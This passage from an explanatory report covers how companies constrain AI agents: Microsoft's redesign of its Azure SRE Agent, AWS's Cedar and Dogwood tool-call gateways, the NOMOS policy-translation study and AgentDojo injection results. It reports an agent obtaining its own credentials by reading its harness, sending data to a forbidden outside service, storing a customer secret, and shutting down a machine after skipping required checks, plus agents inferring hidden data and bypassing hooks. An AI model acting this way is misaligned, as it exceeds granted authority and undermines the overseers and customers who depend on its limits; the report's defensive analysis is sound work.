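The first defect was hard to notice because the gate refused requests when something broke. That is the safe choice, but it made the system look strict when part of the gate had never worked. The defect would even have raised the count of blocked attacks. The only tests that could reveal it were ordinary typed requests that should have succeeded, though a standard code checker would probably have flagged the missing variable too.

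The gate's decisions did not reveal the defects in the approvals, because each decision was correct when the gate made it and the problems arose afterwards. Jing exposed the file problem by putting a decoy file at risk of deletion and running seven variants of the swap. Two of them deleted the decoy. After the repair, none of the seven ran. The reuse problem appeared only when a test submitted a used approval again. The system blocked 77.8% of these attempts before the repair and all of them afterwards.

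A lock that lets only one process write at a time stopped the loss of log entries, but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Lost entries matter for security as well as record-keeping, because the executor and the auditor both rely on the log. The log was complete in the main tests, which ran one action at a time.

The tests could also go wrong. During the first run without the sandbox, two commands reached the live copy of the system and deleted a protected file. A check detected the change, and Jing restored the file and excluded such commands before repeating the run. In another test, a code change silently disabled a fault that was meant to break the system. The share of faults in which the system safely refused to act seemed to fall from 87.5% to 81.2%, then returned to 87.5% once the test worked again. Even then, the system failed to refuse in 4 of the 32 fault cases.

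## How Microsoft rebuilt its Azure operations agent

Jing's gate and sandbox protected a single Windows computer, while Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent works on companies' live cloud systems. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. The agent investigates outages and can repair them, for example by restarting an application or shutting down a virtual machine. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, it can run any command a person can run in `az`, Azure's command-line program.

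Companies use the Azure agent for outages more than for intrusions, but it needs the same kind of privileged access as the alert agent. It reads logs, uses credentials and can take machines offline. If it shut down DC01 to fix a performance problem, nobody could log in, just as if the alert agent had isolated that server.

In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) of Microsoft explain how a year of running the agent led the company to redesign it. They assume the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, either by mistake or because an attacker misled it. A prohibited action should therefore fail when the agent attempts it.

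### Four early failures

None of the four failures that prompted the redesign involved an attacker.

- In an early test, the agent's short-lived access token for GitHub expired. The agent read the source code of its own harness, worked out how the harness logged in, and asked a researcher to complete a new login. It then saved the new tokens in its own files.
- The agent had to interpret a screenshot in an alert but had no tool for reading images. It sent the screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. This was only a test image, but it could have been a customer's data. The prompt had prohibited this.
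- The agent found a credential in a customer's code repository. It repeated the credential in its report on the investigation. It also stored a copy in its memory, along with a reminder that the credential was off limits.
- The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent remembered an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down.

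| Failure | Microsoft's main response | State in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Login the agent obtained itself | Keep the harness and all credentials outside the agent's sandbox | In production |
| Screenshot sent to an outside service | Default-deny egress | In production, but not the documented default for customers |
| Customer's secret saved to memory | Remove secrets from tool output before the model reads it | Internal pilot |
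| Machine shut down after three checks | Human approval of changes, and later a risk score for each action | Approval in production, scoring still being built |

Microsoft also added a layer that sets the agent's tools and memory according to who is using it. This layer addresses a different danger, the risk of a user acting with the agent's permissions instead of their own.

### A separate machine for the agent's code

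At first, the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code the model wrote all shared one machine. Coding assistants often have this layout, but their users are usually watching. Here the agent could read the harness's code and could have altered or stopped any check that ran on that machine. Such a check fails Anderson's first requirement, that the mechanism be tamper-proof.

Microsoft split the system into two parts. The agent's reasoning and the harness stay in a trusted runtime, while the tools and the code the model writes run in a *microVM*, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The two parts exchange only structured requests. Microsoft rejected containers, a lighter form of isolation, because all containers on a machine share one kernel. The agent can start any process inside the microVM, but the code that sets its permissions runs outside it.

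A proxy outside the microVM controls outbound traffic. Under default deny, the agent can still try to send the screenshot to the text-recognition service, but the proxy blocks the request. Microsoft's *Control egress* explains that, on the underlying sandbox platform, default deny works only with full traffic inspection, which also blocks nearly all traffic other than web requests. With partial inspection, the proxy cannot apply deny rules, and most encrypted web traffic passes through uninspected.

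Mehta and Agarwal present default-deny egress as part of the product. But according to Microsoft's *Network Controls*, the default mode is "Unrestricted", which lets the agent reach any address on the internet. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* warns that this creates unnecessary risk in production. However, Microsoft's *Security Overview* says Python code and shell commands can reach only known service domains. A customer can check which description is right by sending a test request from the sandbox to an unlisted address. Until then, it is safer to assume that the screenshot could still get out.

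Customers can choose between two stricter modes. "Limited" blocks connections to any host that isn't on a list. "Azure VNet" sends the sandbox's traffic through the customer's own private network and firewall. This takes more work because the customer has to set aside part of that network for the agent. If the firewall recognises destinations only by IP address, someone also has to keep the list of addresses for services such as GitHub up to date, because the addresses change often and an outdated list breaks the agent.

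Microsoft therefore lets administrators route chosen categories of traffic around the private network, but the customer's firewall doesn't inspect that traffic. The private network covers only the sandbox. According to Microsoft's *Network Requirements*, the built-in Azure tools and some MCP connections run in the trusted runtime, and their traffic leaves from Microsoft's addresses.

When the network blocks a request, the agent reports the failure and continues with the data it can reach. A wrongly blocked request may therefore leave an investigation incomplete without stopping it.

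### Credentials the agent can use but not hold

Programs in the microVM need to log in to other services. If their credentials were stored there, the model's code and any package it had installed could read them. Egress rules don't prevent misuse of a stolen GitHub credential, because the agent has to reach GitHub to do its work. Mehta and Agarwal describe a setup that lets the sandbox use credentials without holding them.

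Suppose the agent has corrected a configuration file and wants to push the change to one branch of a repository, repoB. The push would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent runs `git push` in the microVM. The git program asks for login details in its usual way and receives a *handle*, a string that is worthless anywhere except at the proxy.
2. The request for GitHub, carrying the handle, reaches the proxy.
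3. The proxy checks that the tool call that asked for the handle is still running, that the request is going to repoB, that it is a push to the approved branch, and that nobody has used the handle before.
4. If everything matches, the proxy puts a short-lived real credential into the request and forwards it to GitHub.
5. The result returns to the microVM without the credential, and the handle stops working.

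A malicious package that copied the handle could not use it to push to repoC or to push to repoB again later. PocketOS's agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file, but this microVM contains no such file. If a target service offers only broad tokens, the proxy can still limit access by refusing unwanted requests before they reach the service.

The agent can still push bad code to the approved branch. The handles also protect only the company's own credentials. An attacker could plant their own GitHub token in a log file, with an instruction to use it to upload data to the attacker's repository. To stop that, the proxy would have to reject credentials it had not issued. Mehta and Agarwal do not discuss this case.

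They say that the new design prevents the agent from creating its own login again. This requires both moving the harness's source code out of reach and blocking GitHub's login addresses in the network rules, because GitHub's login procedure is public and a capable model may already know it. The sandbox platform can block these addresses because its rules can cover a particular path on a website as well as the whole site.

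Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about where the real credential goes. *Security Overview*, like Mehta and Agarwal, says that a proxy adds it and that tool code never handles it. A longer Microsoft document says this too, but its step-by-step account says a separate identity service issues a short-lived token "to the tool process". If so, malicious code in that process might read the token while it is valid. The document also claims that the design makes credential theft "structurally impossible", which would be true only if a proxy adds the credential.

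Companies can get this kind of protection without Microsoft's agent. In April, Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced a similar feature, in which code outside the sandbox attaches the credentials.

The proxy would not have prevented the third failure, because the customer's secret was ordinary data in a file that the agent was allowed to read. A command that looks up a database's settings may also return a password. Microsoft was piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the output reaches the model. Such a filter removes only secrets it can detect, so an unusual password could still end up in the agent's memory.

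### Approval for changes

In August 2026, Mehta and Agarwal described the production rule as simple: the agent could read without asking, every change needed a person's approval, and deletions were blocked. The rule treated all changes alike, so restarting a spare test machine needed the same approval as shutting down a machine that other services depended on.

The documentation describes a looser system. In Microsoft's *Run Modes*, an agent in Review mode waits for approval, while one in Autonomous mode acts immediately. New agents start in Review mode, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so customers have to change the default to follow that advice. In an earlier version, Microsoft's *Run modes*, incident plans defaulted to Review and could become autonomous only if someone also changed the agent's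 global setting.

Review mode also covers only operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send emails or post to Microsoft Teams without approval unless an administrator adds further rules. The documentation also describes a ban on deletions as a rule that administrators can add. Mehta and Agarwal may be describing how Microsoft configures the agents it runs itself. Customers should check their settings before relying on the stricter rule.

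Microsoft was also building a guard that scores each proposed action, much like the classifiers that approve actions in Claude Code. The score depends on the operation, the target, and whether the evidence is current and comes from more than one source. Low-risk actions would go ahead, and the rest would wait for a person. Mehta and Agarwal call this the least settled part of their design.

The guard is a probabilistic check, but preventing the shutdown that helped inspire it didn't require one. A written rule called for five safety checks, and the agent stopped following it when it could complete only the first three. A fixed rule at the enforcement point could block a shutdown unless trusted software had recorded all five checks as passed. Probabilistic scoring is more useful where nobody has been able to list the necessary checks in advance.

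The shutdown also involved a simpler fault, which was that the agent acted through a path the approval policy did not intercept. The request would not have reached a person or even a better guard. Microsoft had to close that path before any improvement in judgement could help.

### The confused deputy

The fourth layer exists because one agent serves a whole team. A junior engineer who isn't allowed to restart the production database can ask the agent to do it, because the agent has permission. The engineer might also teach the agent, through its shared memory, that restarting this database is always safe, and the agent might act on that later when an administrator is using it.

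*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this problem its name. In the late 1970s, customers of Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. They could also choose a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system folder so it could store usage statistics there, and the same folder held the company's billing file. One customer, who had no permission to change the billing file, chose it for the debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing records.

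Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the customer's, with no way to indicate which one it was using for each file. Tymshare could have programmed the compiler to reject the billing file by name, but the folder held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file and could not have given it one for the billing records.

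Microsoft's credential handles work somewhat like capabilities, since each grants permission for one operation at one destination. But git still specifies the destination separately, so the proxy has to compare it with the one the handle permits.

Language models make the problem worse because their instructions and data arrive in the same text, whereas Hardy's compiler would not follow instructions written to it in a source file. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggests viewing prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

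In Microsoft's design, the caller's role determines the tools, memory and credentials available before the agent starts to reason. The agent cannot lend a user more authority than the user already has. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes four roles:

| Role | Main powers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | View conversations and incidents | Cannot chat or request actions |
| Standard User | Chat, request actions, schedule tasks, upload documents | Cannot approve actions |
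| Author | Create specialised agents and response plans | Cannot chat or approve actions |
| Administrator | Approve actions and manage connections | No listed limits |

Microsoft's servers enforce these roles, so a user cannot get around them by persuading the model. But some of the documented powers weaken the separation between roles. Mehta and Agarwal say ordinary users cannot change the agent's shared behaviour, yet a Standard User can upload documents to the knowledge base that the whole team's agent consults. A misleading document there could do the same damage as a false memory.

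A more direct weakness is that any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation, according to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*. Tools that match the rule run immediately, even in Review mode, unless an administrator's "deny" rule or a custom check called a hook overrides it. As documented, a Standard User who cannot approve a restart could therefore add a rule that lets the restart run without approval. Microsoft intends these rules as a convenience for on-call engineers, but they let users skip an approval that was supposed to come from an administrator.

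A newer version of the agent avoids much of the problem by having no authority of its own. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a collection of blog posts, the company previewed this version in November 2026 for developers who use its Container Apps service. It works with the developer's own identity, sees only what the developer is allowed to see, and never changes anything. The drawback is that a person has to carry out every repair.

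### Other routes to the same effect

Blocking one tool does not prevent an outcome the agent can reach another way. Takashita found this in a coding agent with a shell, and Mehta and Agarwal report that Microsoft had recently closed a similar gap, in which an action blocked through one tool was still possible through another channel that bypassed the hooks. They had also found that an MCP server could quietly expand what it offered after Microsoft had accepted it, and that the protocol had no way to detect the change. They expect to find more gaps.

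According to the documentation, an administrator can deny any shell command that matches `az * delete *`. That rule covers the tools that run shell, Azure and Kubernetes commands, but not the tool that runs Python, so blocking a Python script that deletes the same resources requires a separate rule.

Hooks can inspect a tool call in more detail, but Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* warns that a list of forbidden commands is "not a security boundary", because an agent can write a command differently or make an equivalent call through another tool. If an agent starts a child agent, a hook attached only to the parent does not apply to the child's actions. By default, a hook that crashes lets the action proceed. Administrators should reverse that setting for any hook meant to prevent harm.

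Microsoft advises customers to rely on tool access policies and run modes for limits that have to hold. But the policies match the text of commands too, and a custom hook can override even a global denial.

Network rules have the same problem. If a company cuts the agent's network path to a private Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs its applications, the agent may still be able to run commands there. Azure's management service has a function for this, called RunCommand, that doesn't need a direct connection. Microsoft warns that network restrictions on the cluster do not control who may use RunCommand, so the company has to withhold permission for it or disable it.

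Permissions at the target service are therefore the most dependable of these limits. If the agent's identity lacks permission to delete a database, the deletion fails whether the request comes from the shell, Python or a child agent. Microsoft explains in its account of permissions that an agent with read-only permissions must ask an administrator to lend it theirs before it can restart a service, even during autonomous incident response. *Security Overview* adds that the agent keeps using the borrowed token until the task ends, so an administrator who approves one step should know what the rest of the task involves.

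The software that enforces an agent's limits can also have flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a missing authorisation check in Azure SRE Agent, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, that let an attacker with some legitimate access gain more. INCIBE published it on 7 August, two weeks before Mehta and Agarwal's essay, which does not mention it. In April, Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) had recorded a separate flaw, in the agent's gateway. Attackers could exploit either flaw without the model misbehaving. Moving limits out of the agent's reach makes security depend more on the surrounding software, which attackers can target directly.

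### Does this allow more autonomy?

Mehta and Agarwal argue that limits set outside the agent let Microsoft give it more freedom. The agent may make hundreds of tool calls during one incident and change its plan at any point. A person who has to approve every step is still operating the system, while approving only the plan leaves everything after it unchecked. Limits on what each action can affect allow the agent to work alone on most steps and leave people to decide about the serious ones. They add that a better model makes mistakes less often but does not reduce the damage a mistake causes.

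The argument is convincing for investigation. Inside a properly closed microVM, the agent can run untested code without asking anyone, because the code can't read a stored credential or contact an unlisted server. The argument is weaker for repairs. Restarting the wrong database uses a permitted tool, a valid credential and an allowed destination, so the first two layers don't limit the damage. Microsoft says that in August it still required approval for every change. Giving the agent more autonomy for repairs depended on risk scoring that Microsoft had not finished.

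The essay also contains no measurements. Mehta and Agarwal don't give error rates from before or after the redesign, or say how many approvals it saved. They also don't report how often the new limits blocked legitimate work, how much delay the proxy added, or how many engineers worked on the rebuild. Some of this should be easy to collect, since the agent's network log already records allowed and denied requests.

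In March, Jain (2026) reported in *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent* that Microsoft was running more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services, and that they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents and were saving more than 20,000 hours of engineering work a month. These figures suggest that the agent is useful, but they predate the essay by five months and don't include how many of the agent's actions were wrong.

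## Amazon's rule-checking gateway for tool calls

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a gateway that checks structured tool calls, in which details such as a machine's name or the size of a refund have their own fields. Microsoft's tool access policies instead match the text of shell commands, and an agent can write the same command in many ways. AWS's gateway is part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for running agents, and its rule-checking feature is called Policy. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the feature's full release in March, three months after a preview.

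AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains the design, which treats the model as untrusted. A call goes through these steps:

1. The model requests a tool, and the harness sends the call to the gateway over MCP.
2. The gateway works out who is calling from a signed login token, and reads the tool's name and inputs from the call.
3. A policy engine compares these with every rule that the company has written in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access decisions.
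4. If the rules allow the call, the gateway forwards it. Otherwise the tool never receives it.

The gateway also leaves out of the tool list any tool that the rules would always deny, much like Uppala's proxy.

Four properties of Cedar make the outcome predictable. The first is default deny, which means that once an administrator attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. A new tool therefore stays unusable until someone writes a rule permitting it.

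Prohibitions also override permissions, so a security team can write a prohibition that no other team can undo by adding a permission. But a broad prohibition can accidentally cancel a permission. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers, so gold customers get no refunds.

A Cedar prohibition has the same effect wherever it appears in the file, so a reviewer can understand it without reading the rules before it. In many firewalls, the first matching rule decides, so moving a rule can let through traffic that was meant to be blocked.

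Cedar has no loops and its rules cannot store anything, so every evaluation ends, usually quickly. This simplicity also lets a tool, Cedar Analysis, turn rules into formulas and prove facts about all possible requests, where ordinary tests cover only a sample. Suppose a rule grants bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and someone narrows the exception to limited-edition orders above 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, although the edit looks stricter because it adds a condition. Cedar Analysis reports the new rule as "more permissive".

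All of this applies only to calls that go through the gateway. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database with `curl` and a token from a stray file, and Amazon's gateway would never have received that request.

### Laptops but never domain controllers

Suppose the alert agent's isolation tool takes two inputs, `machine` and `machineType`. These two Cedar rules let the agent isolate laptops and forbid anyone to isolate a domain controller through the gateway:

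```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"IsolateMachine",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "alert-agent" &&
  context.input.machineType == "laptop"
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"IsolateMachine",
  resource
)
when { context.input.machineType == "domain-controller" };
```

| Request from the alert agent | Does `permit` match? | Does `forbid` match? | Decision |
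|---|---|---|---|
| `machine` LT-101, `machineType` laptop | Yes | No | Allowed |
| `machine` DC01, `machineType` domain-controller | No | Yes | Denied |
| `machine` DC01, `machineType` laptop | Yes | No | Allowed |

Default deny would have been enough for the correctly labelled DC01, because no permission matches. The prohibition becomes useful if a colleague later lets the agent isolate "any infected machine".

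The mislabelled request takes the domain controller offline even though the engine applied both rules correctly. The agent's role comes from the login token, which the model cannot alter, but the model writes the tool's inputs. It might write "laptop" because the inventory is wrong, because it guessed, or because an intruder planted the word in a file. A rule that depends on the model's description of a machine is partly a written rule, since it works only if that description is accurate.

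The company can fix this by checking the machine's name and ignoring the type. The last condition of the permission would become:

```
["LT-101", "LT-117", "LT-204"].contains(context.input.machine)
```

The model can still write a false name, but the tool then isolates the machine with that name, which has to be on the list of laptops. DC01 is safe whatever the model writes, as long as nobody adds it to the list. The company has to update the list whenever it buys or retires a laptop. Alternatively, trusted software could look up the machine's type in the inventory after the model has written the call. This avoids the list but depends on the inventory being right.

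### Which rules can a gateway enforce?

There are rules that no gateway can enforce, however well they are written. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms, such as reference monitors and firewalls, that monitor a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Amazon's gateway works the same way. Such a mechanism can base its decisions only on what has happened so far, not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

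Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, rules whose violation shows at some definite point. Let Γ be the set of acceptable runs, σ a run, σ[..i] its first i steps, and τ any continuation. The condition is:

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps, and no later step can undo the violation. The monitor can act at that point.

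| Rule | When does a violation show? | Can a gateway enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete backups | At the request to delete | Yes, if it recognises the request |
| Send nothing after reading a customer's file | At the first message after the reading | Yes, if it remembers the reading |
| Eventually reconnect every isolated machine | Never, since the agent could still do it tomorrow | No |
| Reconnect every isolated machine within 24 hours | At the deadline | It can detect a violation but cannot prevent it |
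| Act in the customer's interest | Often only later, or by comparison with other choices | No |

"Never delete backups" satisfies the condition because one completed deletion is enough to break the rule. But the theorem does not guarantee that the gateway will recognise the deletion. PocketOS's agent asked Railway to delete a volume that contained the backups. A rule that checked the request for the word "backup" would have let the call through.

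The rule "Act in the customer's interest" has no such point in general. Isolating a laptop keeps its owner from working for a day and may save the whole network. Whether that served the customer depends on what the intruder would otherwise have done, which no log contains. Some actions are plainly against the customer's interest when they happen, but a monitor that stopped only those would enforce a narrower rule than the one written.

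Companies can replace such a goal with stricter rules that a gateway can check, such as "isolate at most five machines an hour". Schneider notes that a stricter rule may also forbid acceptable behaviour, and that the strictest possible rule forbids everything. During a fast-spreading infection, a five-machine limit could block isolations that the customer wants.

A gateway also can't enforce the 24-hour rule. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A gateway can observe that a deadline has passed, but it can't stop time from passing or make the agent reconnect the laptop. For duties like this, a company needs an alarm or a separate program that does the job itself.

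### Rules over a sequence of calls

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it cannot enforce the rule "send nothing after reading a customer's file". Schneider's paper describes a small state machine for almost exactly this rule. The machine starts in a state that allows sending. When the program reads a file, the machine moves to a state that forbids sending, so it only has to store whether a file has been read.

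In August 2026, AWS added this kind of memory with Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) lists failures that single-call checks miss, such as an agent making dozens of trades in a loop, or approving an insurance claim and denying it seconds later. A Dogwood rule can require an earlier event, count events or add up their values.

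The example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares occurred within the past hour. This prevents an agent from selling a thousand shares after getting approval for ten. But the rule doesn't use up the approval, so the agent could make the same sale twice within the hour. The rule also checks only that the approval tool returned "approved", so it adds no protection if the agent can call that tool and get approval without a person.

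Agents often make several calls at once, which can let them exceed a limit on the total. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) recounts AWS's example of a $5,000 cap on transfers, in which an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 together. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all $6,000, because all three are still in progress. Changing one word in the rule, so that it adds up requested transfers instead, blocks the third.

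AWS warns that counts also restart whenever the calling software supplies a new session identifier. If the alert agent could open its own sessions, it could isolate five machines, open another session and isolate five more, so the harness has to control the identifier. Changing a temporal rule also ends the active sessions. A company that tightens a rule during an incident therefore loses the record of approvals already given, and legitimate calls may fail until someone approves them again.

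A rule can look back at most 24 hours, so it cannot enforce a weekly limit. Each rule can use at most three of these history conditions, and one engine can hold 25 such rules. Checks can also take longer as the history grows. According to InfoQ, the biggest drawback is that Cedar's mathematical analysis does not work on conditions about history, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A company that adds these conditions can therefore prove less about its rules, although it can enforce more with them.

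AWS plans to add rules about what must eventually happen. Schneider's result means that the gateway could not enforce those just by blocking calls.

### Translating a written policy into rules

Most companies already have their rules in prose, and someone has to turn them into code. AWS offers a language model that can write the first draft. Software then checks that the draft refers to real tools and inputs, and Cedar Analysis looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contradict each other. Cedar Analysis would catch a rule that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum when the writer meant "or". AWS reports that this drafting and checking process makes the drafts significantly more accurate but gives no error rate.

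*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measures how often such drafts go wrong. Its system has a language model extract rules from a policy document five times, keeps the rules that most attempts agree on, and uses structural checks written in ordinary code to repair or reject those that cannot work. On the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, these checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 draft airline rules (37%) and 7 of 53 draft retail rules (13%).

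The worst defect came from a sensible sentence in the retail policy, which tells the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two that look customers up, so the agent could not authenticate anyone. Another draft required the customer's approval before the agent could check a flight's status. In a separate trial without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

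A stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yu and colleagues used a leading commercial model for the airline policy, one of its 15 final rules would have refused every call, because it required authentication and the airline system has no authentication tool. A check at loading time removed the rule.

Structural checks cannot catch a rule that works but has the wrong meaning. One telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The draft rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are legitimate, yet it passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations, where the rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had ended successfully. Cedar Analysis would probably pass such a rule too, since the rule neither contradicts itself nor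 denies everything. AWS customers can find these mistakes in live traffic by using log-only mode, which records a rule's decisions without enforcing them.

With the repaired rules in force, the gate cut the share of the agent's database changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. These violations were measured with an independent set of hand-written rules. The agent completed 47.6% of its airline tasks with the gate and 39.2% without it, while its success on the shop's tasks hardly changed. It ran on a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, and a stronger model would probably have broken fewer rules without the gate.

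The size of the improvement also depends on how one reads the policy, which requires the customer's explicit "yes" before a change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the airline's original violation rate was 36.8%, not 66.3%. Whoever writes the code has to choose a reading in advance, rather than waiting until the question comes up as a person could.

Some policy clauses never became rules. The model drafted rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12. NOMOS allows any call that no rule blocks, so nothing enforced the missing clauses. Two of them, including one about which card may receive a refund, accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations. Amazon's gateway denies any call that no rule permits, so a forgotten permission would show up as a blocked call. But if the translator permitted refunds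 and forgot the condition about the card, the gateway would still allow refunds to the wrong card.

### The price in refused work and upkeep

Yu and colleagues also tested their gate on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote a one-page policy for each kind of work. They wrote some of these knowing what the attacks were, which may make the gate look better at stopping attacks than it is.

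| Kind of work | Attacks that succeeded: no gate | With gate | Legitimate tasks completed: no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses for travel and banking are small enough to be due to chance. Slack lost 76 points because its normal tasks look like the attacks. The main rule allowed the agent to act only on people, channels and links that the user had named. But to summarise an article Bob posted and send it to the team, the agent must open a link it found in a message, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. The alert agent would have the same problem with LT-117, the infected laptop it discovered in a log. A company can estimate this loss before building anything by counting how many tasks require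 its agent to act on things the user did not name.

The gate decides in about three microseconds and doesn't use a model. Drafting the airline rules took 40 model calls, which cost $1.02 with the commercial model. The human work is a larger burden. For the three customer-service policies, people had to define 34 conditions that the rules could use, such as "the ticket is basic economy", and write code to evaluate each one.

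They also have to keep the rules and the tool descriptions up to date. Millstone and colleagues argue that a tool's schema, the description of its inputs and outputs, needs a named owner and a way to undo changes, because a mistake in the schema opens a gap in the policy. If the next version of the isolation tool adds a `group` input, the agent could name LT-101 as the machine and "all servers" as the group, and the Cedar rule would approve the call because it checks only `machine`. Rules about a tool's output are even harder to write because few tools declare what their output looks like. Only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers did.

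### Permitted calls that return too much

A gateway can make the right decision about a call and still expose protected data in the answer. The gateway that Millstone and colleagues tested therefore also edits what comes back. They added its controls one at a time for an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Controls in force | Trials without a leak or forbidden change | Tasks fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
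| Limits on calls and on which records return | 46.7% | 75.1% |
| The same, with protected fields removed | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| The same, with sensitive values hidden and changes restricted | 88.6% | 65.7% |
| The same, with secrets masked inside free text | 100% | 66.2% |

According to their comparison, the documented Amazon system does not trim returned records in this way. A company that puts Amazon's gateway in front of a customer database would have to trim the records in the tool or the database.

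Written rules mainly affected what the agents said. Across all four models, a prompt with six data-handling rules cut the share of answers containing an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules. Once the data had reached the model, an attacker's instruction in the same text could have led the agent to send it elsewhere.

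The drop in fulfilled tasks in the main comparison is a poor measure of false denials, because Millstone and colleagues chose tasks in which the policy ought to intervene. In 12 of the 71 tasks, the gateway was supposed to refuse the request or hold it for approval, but the scoring still counted these tasks as unfulfilled. Only five tasks needed no intervention, and agents fulfilled 90% of those.

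Some information leaked even with every control in force. In four of 1,065 trials, an agent worked out a hidden email address from the person's name and the company's usual format. In another trial, the agent searched on the hidden email field and read the number of matches, which was two for "@partner" and one each for "yara" and "singh". Every search was permitted, and none of the results contained an address.

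Schneider's paper explains why this is hard to stop. Whether a count reveals an address depends on what the count would have been with a different address, and a monitor observes only the run that happened. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on searching hidden fields, but Millstone and colleagues point out that a blanket ban would also disable legitimate filters that depend on those fields.

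### Agents without well-defined calls

Everything so far assumes that the agent acts through named calls with meaningful inputs, and that somebody can write the rules in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues object that many agents instead operate a screen with clicks and keystrokes, or get a different task each time.

For agents that work through a screen, ceLLMate recovers the meaning of their actions by applying rules to web requests, but it needs information from each website's developers and covers only the browser. CaMeL and a similar system, FIDES, have the agent write its plan as a program, which software can analyse before and during the run. The program still has to call tools with clear meanings, so this approach does not help an agent that can act only by controlling a mouse.

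AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes Rex, which runs agent-written scripts in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the computer. A script can read a log or restart a service only through operations that Rex provides, and Rex checks each one against Cedar rules. The agent can combine these operations however it likes, but it can do less than it could in an ordinary shell, and somebody has to build every operation it needs.

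Changing tasks are harder to handle. Progent, an earlier system, has a model write new rules for each request. When Yu and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, it cut successful attacks from 46.5% to 5.6% but also lowered the completion of legitimate tasks from 79.2% to 62.5%. Their own fixed rules did better on both measures, but they were testing a competing system, so the comparison deserves some caution. Most of Progent's failures came from requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't name the account to pay. The rules written for the request couldn't name it either, so they allowed an attacker's account number.

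The fixed rules have trouble with such requests too. When an account number appeared only in the bill, they blocked both the attacker's payment and the genuine one. Christodorescu and colleagues hope for rule languages that let software work out how each new rule changes an agent's overall access. Cedar Analysis can already do this for rules about single calls, so it could flag a generated rule that expands the agent's access. Someone would still have to decide whether the task justifies the extra access.

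## Permission prompts, sandboxing and automatic approval in Claude Code

Amazon's gateway applies rules written before the agent starts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually works on a developer's own computer and runs whatever shell commands the task needs, so many decisions about what to allow come up only as it works. Anthropic first had users make these decisions through permission prompts. *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) announced a sandbox in which many commands can run without a prompt. *Auto mode*, which lets a classifier approve or block actions in the user's place, followed in March 2026.

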